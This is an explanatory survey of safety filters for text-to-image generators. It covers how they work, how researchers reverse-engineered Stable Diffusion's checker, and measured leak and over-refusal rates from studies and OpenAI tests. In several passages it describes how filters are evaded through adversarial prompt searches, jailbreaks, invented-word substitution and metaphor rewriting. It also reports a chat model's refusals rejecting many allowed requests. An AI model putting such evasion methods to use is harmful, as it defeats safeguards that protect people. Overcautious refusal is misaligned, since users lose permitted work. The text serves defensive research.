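Output filters use similar techniques on pictures. One example is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion version 1. Its code is public, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022) used it to work out what the checker does.

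Suppose the generator has drawn an astronaut on a horse. The checker passes the picture through CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP gives pictures and text embeddings that can be compared directly, so a nude picture should end up near the word "nudity". The checker then compares the picture's embedding, v, with 17 stored concept embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which has its own threshold t:

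block if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

A single match turns the whole picture black. The checker also stores three "special care" embeddings, which represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to any of them, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds. With invented numbers, a picture that scores 0.24 against a threshold of 0.25 would normally pass, but if it also resembled a special-care concept, the threshold might fall to 0.23 and the checker would block it.

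For a while, people using the checker could not tell what it was looking for. The engineer Vicki Boykis (2022) read the code and found only the embeddings of the 17 concepts and thresholds set by judgment. Hugging Face, which distributes the checker in its software library, explained in an addition to the Stable Diffusion model card (*Add safety module functionality to readme*) that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The team gave Rando and colleagues a different reason, that it wanted to avoid exposing users to explicit content.

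Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The checker had no concept for violence or gore, and the software placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people. Yet the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the weights, lists "egregious violence and gore" and impersonation without consent as misuse.

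The gap in the list shows up in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, where the checker reduced unsafe pictures far less outside sexual content. It lowered the share of unsafe pictures only from 32% to 28% for violent prompts and from 23% to 22% for prompts about illegal activity. These small reductions may come from pictures that also contained nudity.

The checker also blocks harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The sample is small, but the contrast is large, and they found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the unsafe concepts. The appendix to *Attention Shift* (2024) lists harmless prompts that produced black images, including "An image of a triangle".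 Schramowski and colleagues decided against using the checker in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because of its false alarms, though they thought it suitable for warning users.

Rando and colleagues suggested that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent far more harm than any output filter. Meng and colleagues' comparison of the checker with Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not support this, though a stricter data filter than the one used for version 2.1 might have done better.

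### What the prompt leaves out, and what the picture leaves out

A prompt filter has to predict what the generator will draw before the picture exists, and the generator adds many details that the prompt doesn't mention. Meng and colleagues used 50 short prompts that combine a country's name with the word "body". The wording is unobjectionable, but these prompts reliably led Stable Diffusion to draw nudity. Zhao and colleagues point to "zombie" and the name of the burlesque performer Dita Von Teese, which are innocent as text but which generators associate with violent or sexual pictures.

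A prompt filter can also block harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues built a test set of 412 prompts about social norms and labeled 63% of them unsafe. Yet at least 85% of the pictures from each of four unprotected generators passed the safety check. A filter that matched the researchers' labels exactly would therefore have refused many requests whose pictures would have passed. But the picture check may have missed some violations, since dancing in a parliament doesn't look like nudity or gore.

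An output filter checks the generated image, so it doesn't have to infer the content from the prompt. The Stable Diffusion checker removed 73% of the nudity that the "body" prompts produced. A word list would have blocked none of those prompts.

However, a picture doesn't show the circumstances in which it was made. A realistic picture of a woman in a swimsuit may show an invented person, a customer who edited her own holiday photo, or a stranger whose photo someone uploaded without asking. The three pictures could be almost identical, but only the last breaks the rule in CompVis's model card against impersonating people without their consent. Whether a picture breaks the card's rule against sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it" depends on where it goes after delivery.

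An operator can narrow this gap by giving the filter more information. Some filters in Gong's third group receive embeddings of both the prompt and the picture, and a service that edits photos can also check the original. Gong puts Stable Diffusion's checker in this group too, which is slightly misleading because the checker never receives the user's prompt, although its stored concepts came from text. Even a filter with all three inputs has no evidence of consent. A company has to get that evidence from outside the generation process or refuse a whole class of edits.

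### Two networks, one prompt

Prompt filters also have a structural weakness because they judge a prompt with a different network from the ones the generator uses to draw it. Developers train these networks on different data and for different purposes, so they may not interpret a prompt the same way. The filter can let through a prompt that seems harmless to it but leads the generator to draw something harmful. It can also block a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture. Both errors happen with ordinary users who aren't trying to get around the filter.

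Zhao and colleagues give the example "naked running is forbidden". A language model can recognize this as a prohibition, but an image generator can't easily draw a prohibition, so it may simply draw naked runners. A filter that interprets language better can therefore do worse, because it may correctly judge the sentence harmless and let the prompt through. To catch such cases, VALOR analyzes the grammar of each prompt and looks for words such as "forbidden" or "banned" attached to something that would be unsafe to draw.

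Developers could reduce the mismatch by building the filter on the generator's own text encoder, so that both start from the same embedding. But the diffusion network has its own associations between words and pictures, and it starts each picture from random noise. The same prompt can produce an acceptable picture on one attempt and an unacceptable one on the next, so no verdict on the prompt alone is right for both. An output filter avoids this problem, but it can judge a picture differently from human viewers, as the black triangle shows.

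Zhang and colleagues also argue that blocking leaves an ordinary user with nothing after a false alarm, and that a clear refusal helps a hostile user work out where the filter draws the line. Their system edits only the part of the picture that it matches to a harmful concept and returns the rest.

### Tools that attach to the generator

Several research groups have built tools that correct a request or a picture in progress and leave the generator's weights unchanged.

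If one of VALOR's checks flags a prompt, a language model rewrites it under instructions that depend on the type of problem. For sexual or violent prompts, the instructions list what to remove and suggest replacements, such as fantasy metaphors and neutral wording. VALOR passes unflagged prompts to the generator unchanged. It then checks the finished picture and, if it is still unsafe, adds a request for an illustration style to the prompt and tries again.

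Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four language models and four generators. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 68% to 93% on the sexual prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, and from 83% to nearly 100% on posts from 4chan. Two methods that edit the generator's weights, ESD and RECE, did about as well on the sexual prompts, at 91% and 93%. VALOR's results depend on the language model. The smallest one missed about a third of the prompts with misleading grammar, while the others missed at most 8%.

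One experiment shows why VALOR doesn't rewrite every prompt. With the checks removed and every prompt sent to the language model, 97.3% of pictures were safe, compared with 96.8% for the full system, so the checks didn't improve safety in this test. They do let people with harmless requests mostly get the picture they asked for, whereas the version without checks treated every safe prompt as unsafe.

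SafeRedir works on the prompt's embedding while the picture forms. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, train a detector that receives the embedding, the half-formed picture and the number of the current step. If the detector finds the combination unsafe, a second component shifts the embeddings of the words responsible. In simplified form:

new embedding = old embedding + α × direction × ‖old embedding‖

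The direction points from unsafe toward safe, and each word has a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how far its embedding moves. With α = 0.5, the embedding moves by half its own length. The network learns these shifts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe element. A mask is meant to confine the change to the words that carry the unsafe meaning, so in "a naked woman sits on a rock by a waterfall" the rock and the waterfall should remain.

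Liu and colleagues used both the prompt text and the half-formed picture because each was unreliable alone. A detector with only the text gave unstable results on deliberately misleading prompts. One with only the picture did little better than guess in the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise.

On prompts that explicitly asked for nudity, SafeRedir suppressed it in 99.8% of cases, compared with 99.4% for MACE, the best of the weight edits, and 93% for ESD. It preserved more of the rest of the scene. A person appeared in 96% of the pictures that should contain one, almost as often as with the original generator, compared with 90% for MACE and 79% for ESD. SafeRedir also worked without retraining on six other models, but they all belong to the Stable Diffusion family and take prompts in the same form, so this is weak evidence that it would work on generators with a different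 design.

The third of these tools is SafePatch. In the notation of the previous section, its correction looks like this:

corrected prediction = ε₀(x, t, c) + S(x, t, c, s)

S is the extra network and s is an instruction for repairing the picture, such as "Add clothes to the person". To make the training examples, a language model changed only the offending words of an unsafe prompt, and the generator drew candidate pictures from the edited prompt. Automated checks and then human reviewers discarded pictures that were still unsafe or had lost part of the original scene. Meng and colleagues also trained S on ordinary captioned photos, to teach it to add nothing when no correction was needed.

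SafePatch reduced the rate of unsafe pictures in every category tested. The rate fell from 32% to 8% for violence, but only from 23% to 12% for hate. SafePatch removed 94% of nudity, barely more than ESD's 93%, so its main advantage is that it works across categories. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from automated classifiers. For one set of adversarial prompts, the classifiers flagged 9% of SafePatch's pictures as unsafe, but people who inspected the same pictures found none that were.

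### Do these tools avoid the "safety tax"?

If Meng and colleagues are right that the "safety tax" comes from interfering with the generator itself, a separate module that stays inactive on harmless prompts should cost ordinary users nothing. They tested this with captions of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs:

| Method | Changes the weights? | Unsafe pictures | Match to everyday captions (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
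|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 27% | 31.3 | 25.2 |
| Safety checker | No | 21% | 30.2 | 26.0 |
| Guidance from *Safe Latent Diffusion* | No | 12% | 29.1 to 31.2, depending on strength | 26.7 to 36.5 |
| ESD | Yes | 20% | 30.4 | 24.6 |
| SafeGen | Yes | 11% | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| SafePatch | No | 7% | 31.5 | 24.9 |

SafePatch does well, but the rest of the table doesn't support a simple rule that changing the weights lowers quality and external tools preserve it. ESD changes the weights, and its FID is slightly better than the original generator's, although its pictures match their captions less well. The safety checker leaves the generator unchanged, but its caption match fell more than ESD's, probably because it replaces blocked images with black rectangles, which match no caption. Zhang and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of up to 99% for some safety filters, but the checker must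 have blocked a far smaller share here, or its caption match would have collapsed. Guidance doesn't change the weights either, yet at its strongest setting it had by far the worst FID. This fits Meng and colleagues' argument, since they count guidance as an internal method, but it also means that keeping the weights frozen isn't enough to protect quality.

How selectively a method intervenes seems to matter more. VALOR matched everyday captions exactly as well as the unprotected generator, as one would expect if it left nearly all of them unchanged. Any loss in quality would then fall on prompts that a tool wrongly flags, and everyday captions rarely include such prompts. A medical illustrator or someone painting a Venus is much more likely to trigger a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues' own test set comes closer to such cases, and VALOR wrongly flagged up to 7% of its safe prompts. Liu and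 colleagues list the suppression of harmless requests as one of SafeRedir's two main risks. None of the three groups ran the kind of composition test that exposed the damage from AdvUnlearn in the previous section.

People who favor changing the weights can object that these tools leave the generator as capable of harm as before. This objection is strongest when someone else holds the weights, a case that neither Liu and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues cover. It also has some force when users can only send prompts, because the unchanged generator draws the harmful picture each time the detector fails.

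SafeRedir's results suggest that this disadvantage matters less on a hosted service than it sounds, since edited generators also keep much of what the edits were meant to remove. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would bring nudity back. It succeeded in 9% of test cases against SafeRedir, 56% against ESD and 63% against MACE. Only AdvUnlearn did better, at 5%, but it badly damages the generator's ability to combine objects. SafeRedir was much worse at blocking Van Gogh's style, which the search recovered in half of the cases.

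Liu and colleagues also tried a search that took SafeRedir's detector into account, and it recovered nudity in at most 8% of cases. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the small drop in success is probably noise, or the search used that information poorly. Stronger attacks might succeed more often.

An operator can combine the two approaches. When Liu and colleagues attached SafeRedir to generators already edited with other researchers' methods, the success rate of the hostile search fell by an average of 44 percentage points. The search had always defeated one of these edits, ConceptPrune, but it failed in 83% of cases once SafeRedir was added.

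## How much does each layer catch when both are in place?

Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests and an output filter, used alone, misses 10% of the resulting pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% get past both (0.2 × 0.1). If every picture that the output filter misses came from a request that the prompt filter also missed, 10% get past both, and the prompt filter adds nothing. Two filters that each wrongly block 5% of allowed requests will together block between 5% and 10% of them, because either one can block a request alone.

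The value of an extra safeguard therefore depends on how much it overlaps with the others, but most of the studies above tested safeguards one at a time. OpenAI has published figures for several layers working together in three versions of ChatGPT's image generator. It tested its own products, mostly with automatic graders. Its prompts differed from one version to the next, so comparisons within a test are much more reliable than comparisons between tests.

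### What the chat model's refusals add to the filters

For the GPT-4o version of March 2025, OpenAI had outside testers, known as red teamers, try to get forbidden pictures out of the system. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and compared two setups, one with only the prompt and output filters and one that added the chat model's refusals. An automatic grader checked for pictures that broke OpenAI's policies and for over-refusal, which means turning down requests the policies allow. OpenAI repeated the comparison on thousands of machine-written conversations and on text prompts that reflect real-world use.

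The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates. Each cell gives the rate with the filters alone, then the rate with refusals added.

| Test prompts | Output that broke the rules | Allowed requests refused | Extra over-refusal per point of rule-breaking removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% | 5.3 points |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% | 11.5 points |
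| Realistic prompts | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% | about 1 point |

On the red teamers' conversations, the chat model removed about a third of the violations that the filters had let through, but over-refusal more than doubled. Over-refusal rose about five points for each point of safety gained, and twice that on the machine-written conversations.

The realistic prompts seem to show an even trade, but the changes are so small that rounding could put the true rate anywhere between a half and two. Equal percentages can also mean very unequal numbers of requests, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are forbidden. If the percentages apply to each group separately, the chat model's refusals would prevent 3 more bad pictures and turn away about 3,000 allowed requests. The real imbalance would be smaller, because OpenAI chose even its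 realistic prompts from sensitive categories, and ordinary requests, such as one for a birthday card, are much less likely to be refused.

The subject of the request matters as well. For erotic content in the red-team data, refusals lowered violations from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 11.6%. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, violations fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, a much larger gain, but over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. One in five allowed requests in that area failed. OpenAI generally permits violence in fiction and art and tries to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in certain contexts, a distinction that is hard to draw before a picture exists. (A third area, instructions for illicit activities, had only 25 red-team examples, and refusals made no difference there.)

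The system broke the rules more often on realistic prompts than in conversations where people were trying to make it break them. OpenAI doesn't explain this. The chat model and the filters may all rely partly on signs of bad intent, which ordinary wording lacks. If so, adding the chat model would help least with realistic prompts, where it removed only 0.3 of the 7.1 points.

OpenAI didn't report what would have happened if it had simply made its filters stricter, which is the alternative an operator would want to compare. It did publish test results for one classifier that it had made stricter, which checks uploaded photos for realistic-looking children. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 pictures, it recognized 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults, and one in five of the pictures it labeled as children showed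 something else. At launch ChatGPT did not edit photos of realistic children, so it could refuse to edit a young-looking adult's own portrait.

### Two filters judging the same pictures

OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 measured the overlap between the layers directly. OpenAI examined the pictures the generator made from 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations. A grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which layers would have stopped each violating picture.

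In instant mode, where the generator draws without reasoning first, 685 pictures broke the rules, or 22%. The image layer, which reviews the finished picture, caught 598 of them. The prompt layer caught 529. The overlap follows from OpenAI's totals:

| | Image layer caught it | Image layer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer caught it | 469 | 60 |
| Prompt layer missed it | 129 | 27 |

Recall is the share of violating pictures that a safeguard catches. It was 87.3% for the image layer, 77.2% for the prompt layer and 96.1% for the two together. Adding the prompt layer to the image layer raised recall by 8.8 points, although the prompt layer caught more than three-quarters of the violations by itself.

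If the two layers made unrelated mistakes, they would both miss 2.9% of the violating pictures (12.7% × 22.8%), or about 20. They both missed 27, or 3.9%. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those the image layer missed. The gap is only seven pictures, and one that large would arise by chance about once in twenty tests. On this evidence, the layers' mistakes overlap slightly more than unrelated ones would, but they come close to the ideal for defense in depth, in which mistakes are unrelated.

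OpenAI ran the same prompts through thinking mode, which is trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Because this mode produced so few violations, OpenAI ran the prompts more than once, for a total of 6,944 pictures, of which 464 (6.7%) broke the rules. The filters did worse on these 464. The image layer caught 76.9% and the prompt layer 47.8%. Together they caught 87.5% and missed 58 pictures.

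The two modes nevertheless ended up in almost the same place. In instant mode, 27 of 3,112 pictures were violations that would have reached the user, or 0.87%. In thinking mode it was 58 of 6,944, or 0.84%. OpenAI's counts also show what would have happened with fewer filters:

| Filters in use | Violating pictures reaching the user, instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
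| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode cuts violations by 70% when there are no filters, by almost half with only the image layer, and by almost nothing with both layers. The filters would have stopped most of the pictures that thinking mode avoided.

The prompt layer's results suggest why. The prompts were the same in both modes, so the prompt layer presumably gave much the same verdicts on them. Its recall fell from 77% to 48% in thinking mode because the mix of prompts that led to violations changed. Violating pictures from prompts that the layer would flag became 81% rarer, while those from prompts it would pass became only 30% rarer. A reasoning model also recognizes and rewrites the requests that a classifier recognizes as harmful, so the remaining ones are subtler. The filters therefore faced harder cases in thinking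 mode, and the drop in recall from 96.1% to 87.5% doesn't mean that they work badly there.

The two layers' errors didn't become more correlated in thinking mode either. Each layer was weaker on the remaining pictures, but 12.5% of the violations got past both, close to the 12.0% expected if their errors were unrelated.

So few pictures are left at the end that chance could hide a real difference. The numbers are compatible with training having cut the final leak by about two-fifths or raised it by half. Thinking mode also has benefits that the final row doesn't show. When it rewrites a request, the user gets a picture instead of a refusal, and if a filter fails or someone gets around it, far fewer violations get through.

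Two features of the test probably make the filters look better than they are. Recall counts only the violations that OpenAI's grader flagged. The grader and the image layer are both reasoning models applying OpenAI's policies, so they may miss the same kinds of violations, which would then not be counted. OpenAI also reported how many of the 685 violating pictures the filters would have caught, but not how many of the other 2,427 they would have blocked by mistake. A system that blocked everything would score 100% on its summary measure, "safe output". The 2025 test showed that this over-refusal is the biggest drawback of adding a layer.

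OpenAI uses another layer for biology. It asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures such as infographics about making toxins, and the expert judged that in limited cases they could help a novice. OpenAI then had its monitor apply a special biological policy to every input and output, and tested the monitor on 772 pictures. It describes recall and precision as comparable to those of its text systems but gives no percentages. It also reviews conversations afterwards and may suspend accounts. These reviews come too late to keep a picture from the user, but they can reveal a pattern across many requests that look harmless individually.

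### Why "blocked" doesn't show what the generator would have drawn

OpenAI reported ChatGPT Images 2.5 differently. Its card of September 2026 covers two models, Sunburst and a faster one called Flare, and sorts the outcome of each adversarial prompt into three groups. Either the user got a safe picture, or the filters blocked the request, or the user got an unsafe picture. OpenAI gives these results for Sunburst, among others:

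| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whenever its moderation resulted in no picture being shown. A check may have stopped the request before generation, or the monitor may have rejected an uploaded photo or the finished picture. The generator drew something only in the last case, and even then the picture may have been harmless. We therefore can't conclude from the sexual row that the generator readily draws sexual pictures and the filters provide nearly all the protection, or from the extremism row that the generator rarely draws extremist pictures.

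So 89.1% is consistent with a generator that would draw explicit pictures on request, and also with one that would have drawn clothed people instead. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data, which makes the second possibility more plausible. The sexual prompts may also have been blunter, and so easier to block early. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have to judge the pictures that the blocked prompts would have produced, as it did for Images 2.0.

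Even so, the columns give an upper limit on recall. If every block had stopped a truly unsafe picture, the filters would have caught 99% of the sexual violations but only 78% of the wrongdoing violations. Any unnecessary blocks would make the real figures lower. More unsafe pictures got through in the wrongdoing category than in any other, and the filters blocked only a tenth of its prompts.

Some categories are very small. The extremism percentages fit a group of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement over Images 2.0, from 2.56% to zero, would be a difference of one picture. Across all prompts, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant.

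The statistically significant changes were a rise in safe pictures and a matching fall in blocks. For hate, Sunburst's share of safe pictures was 5 points higher than that of Images 2.0 and its share of blocks was 5 points lower, while the share of unsafe pictures shown stayed at 0.36%. This resembles the comparison of instant and thinking mode, where safer output from the generator led to fewer blocks but not fewer leaks. But a filter with fewer false alarms would produce the same numbers, so they don't show which layer improved.

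The re-test of Images 2.0 also shows why figures from different cards should be compared with caution. The product leaked 0.84% to 0.87% in April's test and 1.64% in September's. Either the prompts were harder or something about the setup had changed, and the change affected the result more than moving from one model generation to the next did. OpenAI replaced Images 2.5 within two months. According to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, Images 2.6 came out on 4 November 2026.

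### Edits and filters on an open model

Outside researchers can't switch OpenAI's layers on and off, but they can with open-weight models. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Disciplined Diffusion*) collected 6,432 prompts for pornography, violence, disturbing pictures, illegal activities, copyrighted material and political content. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a detector found the harmful element in at least one. The detector was told what to look for with each prompt and was right about 92% of the time.

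The study tested nine methods that act inside the generation process of Stable Diffusion 1.4, six of which change the weights. In a separate test, it attached four filters to the unedited generator, first one at a time and then all together: a word list, a prompt classifier and two image classifiers. In four categories the unprotected generator scored the same in both tests, so the prompts were probably the same. For those categories, the table gives the share of prompts that still produced a harmful picture with the filters and with the two strongest weight edits, MACE and TRCE.

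| Prompts for | No safeguard | MACE | TRCE | Word list alone | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98% | 19% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Terrifying pictures | 85% | 10% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Cartoon characters | 83% | 28% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Political figures | 91% | 0.5% | 6% | 18% | 18% |

The filters did better on pornography and cartoon characters, while MACE did better on horror and political figures. Zhang and colleagues didn't attach filters to the edited generators, though results like these make people want to combine the two. OpenAI's thinking mode shows that an edit can look strong alone but add little once filters are in place.

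No single edited generator achieved all of MACE's or TRCE's results, because the researchers made separate edits for the four kinds of offensive content, for copyright and for politics. Two other methods produced unusable models when the researchers tried to extend them to copyright and politics. The edit against offensive content also lowered MACE's score for matching captions from 31.0 to 25.1, whereas TRCE's fell only to 30.5.

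Combining filters helped much less than one might hope. Across all fourteen subcategories, an average of 79% of prompts produced a harmful picture without safeguards, 11.9% with the word list and 8.9% with all four filters. If the four filters had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 1.4%. One reason is that both picture classifiers were weak, letting through 66% and 51%. Another is that some subjects were hard for all the filters. Prompts for pictures of weapons and conflict succeeded 18% of the time even with all four in place.

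Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. OpenAI found the reverse, with its image layer catching 87% and its prompt layer 77%. The difference probably comes from how they tested. Zhang and colleagues wrote their word list specifically for the categories in their benchmark, and they had a language model polish the prompts until the intended harm was clear, which made them much easier for a word list to catch. Their picture classifiers were also older and narrower than a monitor trained on OpenAI's whole policy. They ran the filters only on harmful prompts, so the word list's excellent results don't show how many innocent requests it would block.

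Different filters failed against different attacks, which is a better argument for layering than the average scores. An automated attack that replaces forbidden words with invented ones got past the word list but did worst against the prompt classifier, because the invented words still had a harmful meaning in the embedding. Attacks that use a language model to write metaphors got past the prompt classifier. Combining the filters improved resistance to both kinds of attack, although some still succeeded.

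Judging by the same benchmark, developers of open models seem to have concentrated their trained-in safeguards on sexual content. PixArt, one of eight generators compared, produced explicit pornography for 21% of the prompts that asked for it, but weapons and conflict for 93%. Zhang and colleagues infer from the pictures that PixArt's weights contain some deliberate suppression of sexual content. In the other categories, such a model would do little to stop what an external filter missed.

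### Cleaning up a request or blocking it

Safeguards can also differ in how harmful the pictures that get through are, which a leak rate doesn't measure. In *A Safety Report* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues compared two commercial systems, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. They describe Nano Banana Pro's approach as "implicit sanitization" because it tends to alter requests to make the pictures safer. They call Seedream's approach "block-or-leak" because it refuses more often, but when a prompt gets past its filters, the picture tends to be highly toxic.

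Nano Banana Pro had the higher rate of safe responses in all three of their tests:

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark of unsafe prompts | 52% | 40% |
| Worst case under jailbreak attacks | 54% | 20% |
| Compliance with rules drawn from regulations | 66% | 58% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a system's safeguards. The difference between the two systems was largest under jailbreaks, where a second line of protection should matter most. Once a jailbreak gets past Seedream's filters, little else seems to stop it, much as in OpenAI's instant mode with the filters removed.

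Outsiders can see only the prompt and the result, however, so the explanation is an inference. A system could tone down a picture because of its generator's training, because a separate language model rewrote the prompt, or because guidance steered the picture while it formed. Only the first of these is a trained-in safeguard of the generator. Nor do the results show that cleaning up requests works well in absolute terms, since Nano Banana Pro still failed on almost half of the standard prompts. (OpenAI's 99% comes from other prompts and another grader, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer.)

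Ma and colleagues also found weaknesses that the two systems share. Both could miss small harmful details in the background and let nudity through when the prompt asked for an artistic style. Both systems reliably suppressed obvious nudity but did poorly on intellectual property infringement and political subversion, where a violation depends on the law or on what the requester means by the picture.

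### When one safeguard disables another

All of the combinations so far either helped or did nothing. Some safeguards can actually get in each other's way, and the clearest candidates are edits to the weights and guidance at generation time. The guidance from *Safe Latent Diffusion* works by subtraction. In simplified form:

safe prediction = guided prediction − μ × [ε(x, t, n) − ε(x, t, ∅)]

Here ε is again the generator's noise prediction, n is the encoded negative prompt (a list of things to avoid), and μ sets how much to subtract.

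This only works if the generator still responds to the words on the list. If an edit has made its prediction for "nudity" the same as for an empty prompt, the bracket is zero and subtracting it does nothing. An edit like ESD could reverse the effect. In the earlier single-number example, ESD lowered the prediction for "nudity" from 0.7 to 0.3, while the empty prompt stayed at 0.5. The bracket changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and subtracting a negative number pushes the picture toward nudity.

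Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures with a kind of preference loss. They made four versions, from a strong edit that changed the generator a lot to a light one that mostly preserved it, and added the guidance from *Safe Latent Diffusion* to each. They used 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 prompts for violence. The table shows how often the result was safe. The "repaired guidance" columns show their proposed fix.

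| Edit | Nudity: edit alone | With guidance | With repaired guidance | Violence: edit alone | With guidance | With repaired guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 95% | 100% | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| Strong | 93% | 94% | 98% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Light | 72% | 72% | 99% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| Lightest | 44% | 48% | 94% | 19% | 58% | 76% |

For nudity, guidance added 5 points at most and sometimes nothing. Another guidance method, SAFREE, lowered the share of safe pictures on the strong edit from 93% to 84%. But the paper's title overstates its results for violence, where guidance tripled the share of safe pictures on the lightest edit, from 19% to 58%. That fits the explanation in the formula, since a generator that has barely unlearned a concept still responds to its name. Guidance lost its effect as the edit grew stronger, so the two safeguards are largely substitutes,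 and an operator who already has a strong edit gains little from guidance.

Shin and colleagues' fix also suggests that the edits had not fully removed nudity from the generator. They collected harmful pictures made with the original generator, added noise to them, and searched for an embedding that made the edited generator predict that noise well, without changing its weights. The resulting embedding works like a word for nudity that the edit didn't cover. They then used it as the negative prompt, which gave guidance something to steer away from again. The search took about 15 minutes per model on one graphics card.

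This improved greatly on the lighter edits but made the pictures somewhat less faithful to the original generator's output. With the light edit and the repaired guidance, similarity to that output, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.77 to 0.63 for nudity and from 0.82 to 0.69 for violence. The repair also depends on the erasure being incomplete, because the search would have found no embedding for a concept that was gone from the weights. The method began as an attack on concept erasure, and Shin and colleagues turned it into a defense.

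This kind of interference shouldn't affect a filter that has its own network, because such a filter doesn't rely on what the generator has learned about the word "nudity". The SafeRedir experiments in the previous section support this, since its separate detector made already edited generators much harder to attack. An output filter should be even less affected, because it receives only the finished picture. The risk is greatest when one safeguard relies on the generator's knowledge of a concept that another safeguard tries to remove.

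### Gaps that run through every layer

One layer can't make up for another if both miss the same harm. Both can miss harm that arises only from a combination, like VALOR's example of pole dancing in congress. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that concept erasure is badly suited to such cases because it removes concepts one at a time. If a developer erases too little, the generator can still combine harmless parts into something harmful, but erasing the parts themselves also removes legitimate pictures of them. A word list has the same problem, since neither part belongs on it. A filter that examines the whole picture is better able to catch such harm, provided its rules mention the combination.

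Both layers are also weak against prompts that don't ask for anything forbidden. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that a simple prompt of this kind, which had already produced graphic sexual and violent pictures in ChatGPT, also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which the violations that survived both filters in thinking mode came disproportionately from prompts that looked acceptable to a classifier.

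Researchers who work on trained-in safeguards now claim less for any single layer. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) presents an erasure method for generators that finish a picture in a few steps, but still advises developers to treat concept erasure as one component of a broader safety pipeline, not as a guarantee. OpenAI made a similar case for its filters when researchers showed that ChatGPT would produce forbidden pictures, replying that it had multiple layers of protection, according to MyJoyOnline. The researchers believed that someone had tried to block their prompt after they reported it in May, but that the block was easy to get around.

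## How easily can the rules be changed in each?

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that rules about pictures differ between companies and countries and keep changing. If a company decides that its generator should no longer imitate living artists, for example, it can put that rule in a filter or in the generator's weights.

### One new rule, two routes

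The work needed to change a filter depends on its type. With a word list, the company adds terms, such as artists' names. With a filter that compares embeddings, it stores a new embedding and picks a threshold. Stability AI could have covered gore this way by adding an eighteenth concept to Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

Changing the rules takes longer with a trained classifier than with a language model that reads them as text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and the classifier infers the rules from the labels. A new rule therefore needs new labels and more training. A language model that receives the policy with every request needs only a new sentence in that policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, check text this way. OpenAI's internal version, Safety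 Reasoner, also checks generated images, and OpenAI says it can update that system's policies faster than it can retrain a classifier.

Whichever filter it uses, the company should then run the old and new versions on a saved set of requests, including some that the rule allows, such as a portrait in the style of Rembrandt. If the new version blocks too much after release, the company can restore the old one.

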